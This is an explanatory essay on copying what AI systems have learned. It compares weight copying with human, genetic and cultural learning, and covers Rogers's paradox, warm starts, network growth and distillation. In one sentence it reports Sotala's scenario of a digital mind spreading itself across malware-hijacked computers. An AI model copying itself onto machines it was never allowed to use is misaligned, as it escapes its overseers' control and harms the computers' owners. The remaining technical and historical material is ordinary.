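# Copying what AI systems have learned: digital inheritance compared with individual learning

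## Why a trained AI system can be copied and a brain cannot

Digital inheritance means copying what one AI system has learned directly to another as data, so that the second system does not have to learn it itself. People have nothing quite like it. Genes pass on the results of evolution, and culture preserves a great deal of knowledge in books, schools and customs, but each person still has to spend years learning that knowledge. For example, a child whose mother speaks four languages is born speaking none of them and has to learn each one.

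Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error, guided by a reward), discussed this contrast in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that every new child has to learn about the world all over again, but that with a digital intelligence one could hope to do the learning once and copy the result into the next system "as a starting place". Sutton expected a huge saving from this, and thought it would matter much more than getting machines to learn from people.

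He did not have today's chatbots in mind. Sutton spent most of the interview arguing against large language models, which learn by predicting human-written text, and the learner he described gets its knowledge from its own dealings with the world. Patel, who defended language models throughout, agreed that AI will need this kind of sharing whether or not it starts from them. So the argument doesn't hang on that dispute. It does need four premises:

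1. Learning is costly.
2. The result of learning sits somewhere in a form that a machine can read out.
3. That form runs on other hardware.
4. The next learner can use it.

Suppose learning from scratch takes an amount of work *L*, copying takes *c*, and adapting the copied knowledge to the next learner's circumstances takes *a*. If *n* learners each start from nothing, the total is *nL*. If one learns and the rest inherit, it is *L* + (*n* − 1)(*c* + *a*). Inheriting takes less work whenever *c* + *a* is less than *L*. For a trained network, *c* is tiny. The size of *a* is much less obvious, but Sutton gave a reason to think it isn't zero when he told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to put everything a worker needs into a system in advance. These totals measure only work, not the chance that some of the inherited knowledge is wrong.

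Human learning takes a lot of time and money. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, counts nine months of gestation and then close to two or even three decades before a person can do productive work, and cites a US estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child over eighteen years. That money also buys food and housing, so it is only a loose measure of what learning costs. The obstacle to copying a brain is reading out what it has learned.

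### What there is to copy

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that starts with numbers representing a piece of text or an image. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. It repeats these steps through many layers to produce an answer, such as a probability for each possible next word. Before training, the weights are usually random and the answers are useless.

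Training means changing the weights until the answers improve. The training program feeds in an example, measures the error *E* of the network's answer, and works out for each weight *w* how the error would change if that weight went up a little. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. Backpropagation is the standard method for finding all those slopes at once, by working backward from the error through the layers. Training a large model repeats the step over an enormous amount of data, and the computation used is called the model's training compute.

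The result of training is easy to copy because it is a set of numbers. Suppose a network predicts how stuffy a room will feel from its temperature and humidity, using two weights that training has set to 0.8 and 0.3. Anyone can write down those two numbers without understanding why they work. A second computer that runs the same formula with the same numbers will make the same predictions without any training of its own. Copying a large model involves far more weights, and the second computer must also have the network's design, because the weights are useless without the formula they belong to.

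A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights at one moment in its training. Running a model means loading a checkpoint and putting inputs through it, usually without changing the weights. The computation this uses is called inference compute. Each running copy, with its own conversation or task, is called an instance. Two instances of the same model start with identical knowledge and dispositions, but they can give different replies to the same question because most chat systems pick each word partly at random.

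An instance normally keeps what it learns during a conversation in its working memory, without changing its weights. Sutton wants systems that keep learning while they work, and he told Patel that in such systems the new information would go straight into the weights. The instances would then diverge. Patel asked whether the idea of one model with many copies would still apply. Sutton replied that there would still be copies and instances, and that one would want to share knowledge across them.

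### How long a copy takes

Take a model with a trillion weights, each a 16-bit number. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so the checkpoint is 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. In bits that is 16 trillion. A network link that carries 100 gigabits per second moves 100 billion bits each second, so the transfer takes

(16 × 10¹²) / (1 × 10¹¹) = 160 seconds.

Any machine that has received the file can send it on, so the number of copies can double every 160 seconds. Ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024 in about 27 minutes, if every machine has a link that fast and uses all of it.

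To keep training the copy as well as run it, a lab needs a larger file. Common training methods store a more precise version of each weight, plus two running averages used to adjust that weight in later steps. At 12 bytes per weight, the file is 12 terabytes and takes 16 minutes to send over the same link.

The 160 seconds needed to copy the model are not comparable to the length of a human education, because they exclude the training, which somebody had to pay for first. Each copy also needs hardware and electricity to run. A trillion 16-bit weights alone fill the memory of twenty chips with 100 gigabytes each. Sotala wrote that copying a digital mind requires only access to the hardware to run it, which is right, but a model of this size needs a lot of hardware. Hardware is also the limit in his own example, in which a mind spreads itself over hijacked personal computers. He arrived at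 12,000 copies, a ceiling set entirely by how many machines the best malware could capture and how fast they were.

### Mortal and immortal computers

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, distinguishes two kinds of computer to explain why an AI system's weights can be copied and a brain's knowledge cannot. He presented this distinction in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a Cambridge lecture of May 2023 described in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and explains it more fully in the abstract of a later talk.

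Digital computers keep software separable from hardware. Manufacturers build every chip of a given type to carry out each instruction in the same way, so exactly the same model can run on different machines. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls such a model immortal. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, a summary of a talk he gave in June 2025, adds that the model can survive the total destruction of its hardware as long as its weights, or connection strengths, still exist somewhere. "Immortal" is a strong word for this, because owners can delete the files, and a checkpoint is of little use if nobody has kept the software to run it.

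Separating software from hardware requires high energy use and precise fabrication, according to Hinton. A digital chip represents each bit as one of two well-separated voltages, and spends energy keeping them apart so that electrical noise cannot turn a 0 into a 1. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers this way takes many switching operations. An analog circuit can multiply with one component, because the current through a conductor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, and the conductance can serve as a weight. But no two such components are manufactured exactly alike, and they change with heat and age.

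That variation would break an ordinary program, but a computer that learns might tolerate it, because learning can adjust each setting to how its component actually behaves. Hinton suggests that designers could go further and exploit the variation, giving up the separation of software from hardware to get very low-power computation. The learned settings would then suit only the device that produced them. If an engineer moved them to a second device, whose components all differ slightly, the small discrepancies would add up over many layers to a different and probably useless calculation. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge is lost when the device fails.

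An engineer could read out every setting of an analog machine and Sutton's argument would still fail, because the settings won't work on any other machine. A brain is even harder to copy, because no instrument can read the strengths of all the synapses (the connections between nerve cells) in a living human brain. Even if one could, those strengths couldn't be transferred to another brain, because no other brain has the same wiring.

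Mortal machines can pass on what they have learned only by teaching. In Hinton's account, a younger analog computer learns to mimic the outputs of an older one, which he describes as slow and painful. An analog machine also needs a learning procedure that works without a good model of its own components, and no procedure yet found for analog hardware scales nearly as well as backpropagation, which digital machines can use. Hinton concludes that big digital systems, for all the power they use, probably acquire knowledge much better than brains do.

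*Mortal Computation* (2023) draws the same distinction but argues that artificial general intelligence may require computation that is inseparable from its physical medium. This might be true, though the language models now in wide use run on digital chips and are far from this kind of computation. By the paper's own definition, a mortal system's knowledge, behavior and quirks all cease to exist when its hardware fails, so a field that adopted such systems would give up the copying that Sutton counts on.

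### Copying, succession and pooling

Sutton's phrase about copying what was learned into "the next one" is ambiguous. If the next system has the same design, copying the weights exactly is enough. The copy then has everything the original learned, including its mistakes, without any learning of its own. Copying adds no new knowledge, so if the original model cannot read Hungarian, its copies cannot either.

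A successor is a later model that takes over some of what an earlier one learned but differs from it in size, design or training, so the old checkpoint may not fit it. If the earlier network has 80 layers and the new one has 120, there are no old weights for 40 of the new layers. If the layers also differ in width, the weights for the other 80 don't fit either. Developers can try a warm start, which begins training from the old weights instead of random ones and uses some scheme to fill the gaps. Or they can use distillation, which trains the new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the old one, the teacher. This is essentially the method Hinton prescribes for his mortal machines. A digital model may therefore also have to rely on teaching when the next system has a different design, although its owner can query it millions of times without tiring it. The 160 seconds in the worked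 example does not measure how well this kind of transfer works or how much it costs.

Pooling is a different matter again. Several copies start out identical, learn from different data, and end up with different weights, and the aim is to make one model that has what all of them learned. Hinton's recipe is to average the changes. If copy *i* has changed a given weight *w* by Δᵢ, all *n* copies adopt

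*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

and do the same for every other weight. He credits this, and the vast amount of information it lets copies exchange compared with people talking, for chatbots that know thousands of times more than any one person. Sutton was less sure. He wondered, talking to Patel, whether a copy sent away to learn something very new would have changed too much to merge back in, and he worried about what else it might bring with it.

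Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists duplicability and memory sharing as separate advantages of digital minds, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronizing their databases, so that all of them know whatever any one learned in the previous hour. He added that transferring memories directly requires a standard format for representing them, so it would not work between just any two machine intelligences. Sotala likewise distinguishes copying a whole mind from transferring a single skill, and says that the transfer works to the extent that skills come in self-contained modules. It is not clear that they do in present-day neural networks, where the same weights can contribute to many skills.

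### Earlier versions of the argument

Bostrom (2009) had already made nearly the same case that Sutton made in 2025. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, he wrote that each new copy of an artificial intellect could start life fully fledged, with all the knowledge that its predecessors had accumulated. This overstates what copying does. A copy has what its own original knew, which includes everything the predecessors knew only if nothing was lost in any earlier handover between models, and those models may have had quite different designs.

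In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that scientists might learn to model small brain units, such as single cells or synapses, well enough to predict how each one responds to its neighbors. They could then take a brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the whole as software, which he called an upload. He compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which programmers can do without understanding the program if they know the language it was written in. Nobody has uploaded a human brain, but if somebody did, the resulting human mind would meet Sutton's premises. Brains cannot be copied with existing technology, but that may not always be true.

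Hanson's essay contains much of what people now say about copied AI systems. Uploads with wiring to read a brain state out and write it in could keep backups and make copies. A copy would be identical to its original at first and then diverge with experience. Copies would need no upbringing or professional training; in his example, a copy of a contract lawyer is immediately another contract lawyer. He expected the economics to resemble those of software, with a large initial training cost to recover through sales. But he thought a copy in a new job would still have some learning to do, because jobs differ and people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. A large family of copies would also have less diversity of thought. If minds became less able to learn after some centuries of experience, it would make sense to invest only in backups from before that point.

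Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, questioned whether machines should learn at all in *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983). According to Scott's *Learning* (1983), Simon noted that human learning is tedious and inefficient and that expertise takes a long time to pass from one person to another, whereas a simple copy operation can transfer one program's knowledge to any number of others. Simon took this as a reason to program knowledge into computers directly instead of giving them human-like learning.

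Scott answered that expert knowledge often cannot be written down as rules. He was discussing expert systems, programs that held an expert's knowledge as explicit rules. Building one took at least two people, the expert and a programmer who tried to turn the expertise into rules. A chess grandmaster, for example, cannot write down a procedure that reproduces his play. A machine would have to learn that kind of knowledge from experience, which might take as long as it takes a person. But as Scott granted Simon, its owner could then make a thousand copies of the final state, whereas every human expert has to go through the experience individually. Scott regarded copying and learning as complementary, and held that only learning can create new knowledge structures.

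## When copying pays and when learning for oneself pays: evolution and culture

In Scott's view, copying spreads knowledge and only learning creates it. That does not settle how much of each a population needs. Biologists have studied this question for decades, because animals also inherit some abilities, copy some from other animals and work out the rest for themselves.

### What genes pass on

Genes cannot carry a full list of a human brain's connections, let alone what the brain has learned. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the human genome at about 10⁹ bits. The cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and a list of its connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, by the Anthropic researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2025), gives a larger figure for the genome,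 700 megabytes after compression, of which at most a few hundred megabytes concern the development of the nervous system. By either estimate, the list is more than 100,000 times the size of the genome.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and one of Shuvaev's co-authors, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* doesn't have it, because it has only 302 neurons and its genome could hold the full table of their connections about two thousand times over. In larger brains, the genome has to hold rules for growing the wiring instead. "Connect to your four nearest neighbors" is a short rule that can wire a grid of any size. But it is harder to see how short rules could give a spider the ability to build a web soon after birth.

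Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can hold a skill. They trained a network with 636,010 adjustable numbers to recognize handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to its connection strengths, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle 500 times. The resulting genome of 1,973 numbers could produce a network that read 94% of digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for a random one.

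In a test on color photographs, networks built from the compressed genome began well ahead of ordinary ones but then improved at the same rate. The digit genome slowed learning slightly when the researchers moved it to pictures of clothing.

One result suggests that inheriting an exact copy is not always best. Researchers trained a network to run a simulated cheetah, then raised gravity by 50%. A network rebuilt from a compressed genome adapted much faster than an exact copy of the fully trained weights. Training without compression had produced odd tricks, such as gliding along on the cheetah's back, and the exact copy had to unlearn them first. The experiment used only one simulated body, so it is weak evidence of how often compression would help in larger systems.

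### Baldwin and Lamarck

The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Genes do not transmit learned knowledge, but learning can still influence evolution. If animals that can learn a useful behavior survive more often, selection will favor genes that make the behavior easier to learn, until much of it is innate. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin.

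Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism's brain had 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of setting them was any use. Each gene either switched a connection on, switched it off, or left it open for the organism to learn. At the start about half the genes left their connection open. An organism then had 1,000 tries in its lifetime, each of which set its open connections at random, and it stopped if it hit on the right combination. Its fitness, which determined how many offspring it could expect, was

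1 + 19*n*/1000,

where *n* is the number of tries it had left. An organism born with the right wiring scored 20, and one that never found it scored 1.

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections would score no better than one with none, so selection could not favor it. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to search and a 62% chance of finding the right one in time. One with fifteen correct and five open needs about 32 tries and scores about 19.4. More correct genes therefore meant more offspring, and over the generations the wrong settings disappeared. Children still inherited only their parents' genes, including the open ones, and had to repeat the search. Many connections stayed open because selection only weakly favors a score of 20 over 19.4.

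Under Lamarckian inheritance, the first organism to find the combination would have had children born with all 20 connections set correctly. Copying a model's weights passes on what it learned in the same way. Shuvaev and colleagues' method is also Lamarckian, as they acknowledge, because it writes the results of training back into the genome. But a child with no open connections cannot adapt if the useful combination changes. A copied network can adapt only if somebody can continue training it.

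### Culture that accumulates

People pass on what they have learned by example and instruction. Their culture is cumulative, meaning that knowledge and technology grow more complex over the generations. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) notes that only human culture has clearly produced advanced technologies that no individual could invent alone. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that this kind of learning is essential to explaining how, in the last 60,000 years, humans came to occupy a wider range than any other land species.

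Cultural accumulation depends on how accurately people copy. According to *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), laboratory studies have produced conflicting results on whether people need to see how something is made or only the finished product. In more realistic studies of early stone toolmaking, imitating the maker's actions was not enough to preserve the technique, so teaching by gesture or language may be necessary.

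Anyone can copy computer code exactly. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* describes contests in which entrants could see and reuse each other's programs. Only 3.8% of entries had at least half new lines, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading entry at the time.

### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) showed that copying need not make a population better off, even when it takes little effort. He imagined a species whose environment is always in one of two states, each of which calls for a different behavior. An animal has fitness *w* + *b* if its behavior suits the current state and *w* − *b* if it doesn't. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which either state is equally likely.

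Some animals are individual learners. They always discover the current state, but the effort reduces their benefit by a fraction *c*, so their fitness is *w* + *b*(1 − *c*). The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which doesn't reduce their fitness in the simplest version. Suppose *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.2. A copier then has a fitness of 2 with the right behavior and 0 with the wrong one, while an individual learner has 1.6.

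A copier's fitness depends on the age of its information. The animal it copied may itself have been a copier, and so on back to one that actually examined the environment. If a share *p* of the population copies, the chance that this happened *τ* generations ago is *p*^(*τ*−1) · (1 − *p*). The chance of no disturbance since then is (1 − *u*)^*τ*. After a disturbance, the old behavior is as likely to be wrong as right, so its expected benefit is zero. Adding up all the possible ages gives a copier's fitness:

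*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

| Share of copiers | Copier's fitness | Individual learner's fitness | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 35% | 1.72 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| 62.5% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 1.29 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| All | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

When copiers are rare, a copier does well because almost everyone it could copy is an individual learner. Its information is only one generation old, and it gives up 0.2 in accuracy to save 0.4 in effort. Copiers therefore have more offspring and become more common. As they do, they copy each other more often, and their information gets older. The population settles at 62.5% copiers, where copiers and individual learners do equally well.

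At that point average fitness is 1.6, the same as if nobody copied, because an individual learner's fitness doesn't depend on what others do, and at equilibrium the copiers' fitness must equal it. Making copying easier doesn't raise the average. If copying used up a fifth of the benefit, the population would settle at 25% copiers instead of 62.5%, with the same average of 1.6. Before equilibrium, copying does raise the average, which peaks when a little over a third of the population copies, but individual animals do better by copying until that gain is gone.

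Rogers thought human culture plainly helps people survive, so his model had to be missing something. He listed four possible omissions: successful individuals might be copied more often, copiers might prefer better behaviors, individual learning might improve what an animal has copied, and animals might choose how to learn based on the information available.

### Copying first and learning when that fails

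Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995) that Rogers's result holds as long as copying only saves the copier the effort of learning. Culture can raise average fitness if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. One way it can do this is by letting an animal learn for itself only when that is easy and reliable, and copy otherwise. An animal that cannot copy has to try to learn even in the hard cases. The website Becoming Human gives the example of heating stone to make it easier to shape. A few people may come across a clue that makes this obvious, but most would find it very hard to work out.

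Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a simpler rule: copy first, and learn for yourself only if the copied behavior turns out badly. If everyone in the example above follows this rule and can tell whether a behavior works without losing any fitness, everyone ends up with the right behavior. A disturbance occurs in 20% of generations and changes the state in half of those, so copying fails 10% of the time. Individuals learn for themselves only in those cases, and doing so lowers their fitness by 0.4. The average fitness is therefore 2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.96, well above 1.6.

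Enquist and colleagues also allowed for mistakes in both copying and individual learning. They found that their rule always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once the rule is common, neither strategy can replace it unless copying is very inaccurate or takes much more effort than individual learning, or the environment is highly variable. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, simulates a version in which individual learning succeeds only half the time, and critical learners, who follow the rule, almost take over the population. With its settings, an individual learner's fitness is 1.3. A critical learner's fitness works out to about 1.6 when the type is rare and rises to 1.9 when it makes up the whole population, because critical learners give each other more correct behavior to copy.

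Copying first depends on noticing when what was copied is wrong. People can tell within hours that a meal was bad, but they might not notice for years that they are mistaken about which crops exhaust the soil. Checking must also take less effort than learning for oneself, or there would be no reason to copy first.

### The social learning strategies tournament

Rogers's animals follow fixed and very simple rules. *Why Copy Others?* (2010), by Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews and nine co-authors, reports a computer tournament that compared a wider range of strategies. Entrants competing for a first prize of €10,000 submitted 104 strategies for living in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviors. Most behaviors had low payoffs, a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time.

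In each round an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. An agent that innovated learned a new behavior at random, along with an accurate figure for its payoff. An agent that observed saw what one or more other agents were doing, sometimes with mistakes, and sometimes learned nothing new. An agent that exploited used a behavior it already knew, and this was the only move that earned anything. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and agents that had earned more were more likely to produce the replacements. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together under a range of conditions.

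The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. Across all the entries, strategies that relied more on observing tended to score higher. This was surprising because observing took as long as innovating and was less accurate. Rendell and colleagues explain that the agents filtered information for each other. An agent usually performs the best behavior it knows. If it knows five behaviors picked at random, the best of them will have, on average, 2.3 times the payoff of a random one, and anyone who observes the agent learns that behavior without trying the other four. Successful strategies spent little time learning and learned mainly when payoffs had just dropped, a sign that the environment had changed.

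The tournament does not refute Rogers, because it scored each strategy by its share of the population. That share measures how well a strategy spreads, and in Rogers's model copying spreads even after it has stopped helping.

Miu and colleagues later ran a second tournament with 51 entries and a fourth move, Refine, which improved a behavior the agent already knew and let others copy the improved version. Copying was still the most efficient way to learn. Refining raised the payoffs available to everyone, but it was generally not worthwhile for the agent that did it, and agents that simply copied did best once others had done a lot of refining.

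### Copying from an AI system

People now copy from AI systems that themselves learned largely from people. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added such a system to Rogers's model and simulated 1,000 people in a world with a 1% chance of changing at each step. Individual learning succeeded about 63% of the time after the model's penalty for learning alone. Asking the AI carried no penalty, and the AI's chance of being right matched the share of people who had been right the step before. The population's average understanding settled at 0.58 on the paper's scale, the same as without the AI.

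Collins and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the AI unavailable whenever individual learning had better odds greatly reduced people's reliance on it but left the average unchanged. Letting people see the AI's answer and learn for themselves if it was wrong, which is the critical rule again, raised the average, though by less when the world changed quickly. The simulated people could always tell whether an answer had worked, but real people often can't, and Collins and colleagues cite evidence that they may accept a model's wrong answers as correct.

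Updating the AI more often helped up to a point, after which it added almost nothing. Everyone's understanding improved substantially when the AI could learn easily and well directly from the world, but fell when it learned easily but badly, unless people checked its answers.

In another version, each use of the AI cut a person's ability to learn alone by 10%, so that ten uses would leave about 35% of it. Average understanding then settled lower than without this loss. It stayed high if people could also learn from each other, even with a higher penalty for doing so, because they gradually switched to learning from people, which didn't reduce their ability. These are very simple simulations, with one AI and one right answer at a time, and Collins and colleagues offer them as a guide to intuition.

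### What digital copying changes

Rogers's simplest model already assumes that copying is effortless and perfectly accurate, so the ease and accuracy of digital copying do not alone exempt it from his result. Exact copying also removes a useful filter. Someone who copies a person's behavior usually sees the best that person can do, while an exact copy of a model's weights includes faults that nobody has noticed. A developer can partly restore this filter by testing several checkpoints and copying the best one.

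More importantly, a developer can choose what to copy, whereas Rogers's animals copy at random and mostly end up copying other copiers. The developer can make every instance directly from the model that learned most recently. With the numbers used above, each copy would then have a fitness of 1.8, however many there were, and the fitness lost by one learner would be negligible when spread over a million copies. Digital copying is also faster. Rogers calculated that if 90% of people copied, their behavior could closely match the environment only if the environment changed about once every 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years, while a chain of ten digital copies can take less than half an hour. If the developer also retrained the model ten times as often, the chance of a disturbance between updates would fall from 20% to about 2%, and each copy's fitness would rise to about 1.98.

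This works because one owner pays for the learning and benefits from all the copies. When others can freely use what a learner discovers, each has a reason to leave the exploring to someone else. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which this leads to too little exploration overall, although experiments with people have given mixed results. AI developers who can freely copy each other's models could also explore too little, though this is less of a problem where an owner can keep its weights private.

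The world keeps changing after an AI system is copied, so someone still has to find out what has changed. If Sutton is right that the world is too big to learn in advance, the copies may also meet things the original never encountered. In Rogers's model, copies of a learner that nobody updates start with a fitness of 1.8 and fall to 1.11 after ten generations, barely above the 1.0 they would get by guessing.

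## Passing knowledge to a successor of a different size or design

An exact copy is no better than its original, so a developer who wants a better model has to train the copy further or move its knowledge into a network of a different size or design. The available methods differ in how much of the old model they keep and how far the new one can depart from it.

### Training on from the old weights

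The simplest method is a warm start that keeps the same design: the successor starts with the old model's weights and is trained further on new data or with a better method. This training can overwrite some of what the old model learned.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, measured the saving on Atari games. They took a network called DQN that had almost stopped improving after 200 million frames of play, gave it a newer rule for turning errors into weight changes, and trained it for another 20 million frames. It then played as well as a DQN trained with the newer rule from the start for 400 million frames. The extra training took a few hours on one graphics chip (GPU), while training from scratch took a week. Only someone who already has the old network gets the full saving, because those few hours don't include its original 200 million frames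 of training.

With the original training step size, the old network did not improve, but with smaller steps its score rose by 50% within a million frames. After the 20 million frames, further training brought smaller and smaller gains. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the network's three-layer design and its old learning algorithm, which a warm start of this kind cannot change.

### Enlarging a network without changing its output

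A developer can also make the network bigger before training it further. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to do this so that the larger network computes exactly what the smaller one did. The method widens a layer by duplicating some of its units (artificial neurons) and reducing the weights that lead out of them.

Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by 0.5 and 1, adds the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The next layer multiplies the result by 0.8. For inputs of 1 and 2, the unit produces 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 and contributes 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 to the next layer. If we add a copy with the same incoming weights and give both units an outgoing weight of 0.4, each produces 2.5 and contributes 1, so the total is still 2. This works for any inputs, because the two units always produce the same number. For *k* identical units, the method divides each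 of the original outgoing weights by *k*.

Because the twins are identical, training would find the same slope for both and change them in the same way, so they would keep doing the work of one unit. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the new copy's weights, unless the training method already includes randomness that affects the twins differently. With the noise, the larger network matches the old one only approximately at first.

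One way to deepen a network is to insert a layer in which each unit passes on one input. This works only if applying the unit's function a second time changes nothing. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero meets this requirement, because outputs such as 2.5 and 0 stay the same when it is applied again. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that the older sigmoid and tanh functions do not meet it. The sigmoid, for example, turns 0 into 0.5 and would then turn 0.5 into 0.62. In the earlier example of an 80-layer model and a 120-layer successor, the 40 extra layers could all start as pass-through layers if the design allows it.

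Chen and colleagues tested widening on image recognition. Their small network had about 30% as many weights in most layers as a standard one. After they enlarged it to the standard size, it reached its final accuracy in about 3 million training steps, while a standard network with random starting weights needed about 5 million to match it. They also tried a more general method, in which a student of any design learns to predict the values inside the teacher's layers, but found no worthwhile speedup. Function-preserving growth works well but only produces larger networks of the same general kind.

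A related trick turns a dense model, which uses all its weights on every input, into a mixture of experts. In this design, some layers contain several alternative blocks called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. The developer copies the dense model's block into every expert. If the router gives two chosen experts shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and both still compute the old block's output *B*, the result is 0.7*B* + 0.3*B* = *B*. The shares only have to add up to 1, so even an untrained router leaves the output unchanged. The experts then become different during training because the router sends them different text. The new model can store more knowledge, but the computation for each input grows much less than the number of weights.

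### OpenAI Five and its retrained version

OpenAI used this kind of growth many times to build OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they could not keep the design fixed for the ten months of training, because they kept giving the system new information and new moves, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. Their solution, which they called surgery, was to rebuild the network to fit the new setup while keeping its skill, exactly where possible and approximately elsewhere. They performed more than twenty surgeries and made many failed attempts. They moved the system to a new version of the game only eight days before the match with the champions, too late to train a new system from scratch.

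Berner and colleagues later trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). Rerun used 150 and took two months. At that rate, starting from scratch after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months and about 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues call their version of this calculation naive, because without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes.

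But Rerun also became a much better player, winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It used a fifth of the computation and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had leveled off at a lower level of play. If OpenAI had known the final setup in advance, inheriting would have been a mistake, but it needed OpenAI Five to find the code and settings that Rerun used. With only one run of each kind, the comparison does not show whether the old weights or poor settings earlier in training held OpenAI Five back.

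### Distillation

If the old weights do not fit the new design, the developer can use distillation instead. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token *v* a probability *p*(*v*), and the student gives it *q*(*v*). Distillation adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference between the two, for which a common measure is

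*D* = Σ *q*(*v*) · ln( *q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*) ),

summed over all tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and only three continuations are possible:

| Next word | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Before training, *D* = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.19. After training, it is about 0.02, and it would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities that "sofa" is twice as likely as "roof", which it couldn't learn from ordinary text showing only that the next word was "mat".

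A simpler version ignores the probabilities. The teacher writes a large number of answers, and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text. This works between any two designs and needs only the teacher's output, so a company's rivals can do it too. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes two weaknesses of training on the teacher's answers. The student trains only on situations the teacher encounters, so one early mistake can lead it into a situation it never trained on. It may also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

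On-policy distillation avoids the first problem by having the student write the answers while the teacher scores every token. The penalty for a token is ln(*q*/*p*). In the example, the untrained student gets a penalty of 0.69 for writing "sofa" and a penalty of −0.56, in effect a reward, for writing "mat". Reinforcement learning typically scores only the whole answer, which does not show where the mistake was. Thinking Machines Lab describes a small model that treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave the largest penalties where the reasoning first went wrong and almost none to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

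### What distillation saves

Alibaba compared the two methods while developing its Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its researchers took a model with 8 billion weights that had already learned from teachers' written answers, and continued training it in two ways:

| Training | AIME 2024 (math) | AIME 2025 (math) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
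| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. According to the report, distillation also extended the range of problems the student could solve at all. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. But that contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem, as it is on the 2025 contest.

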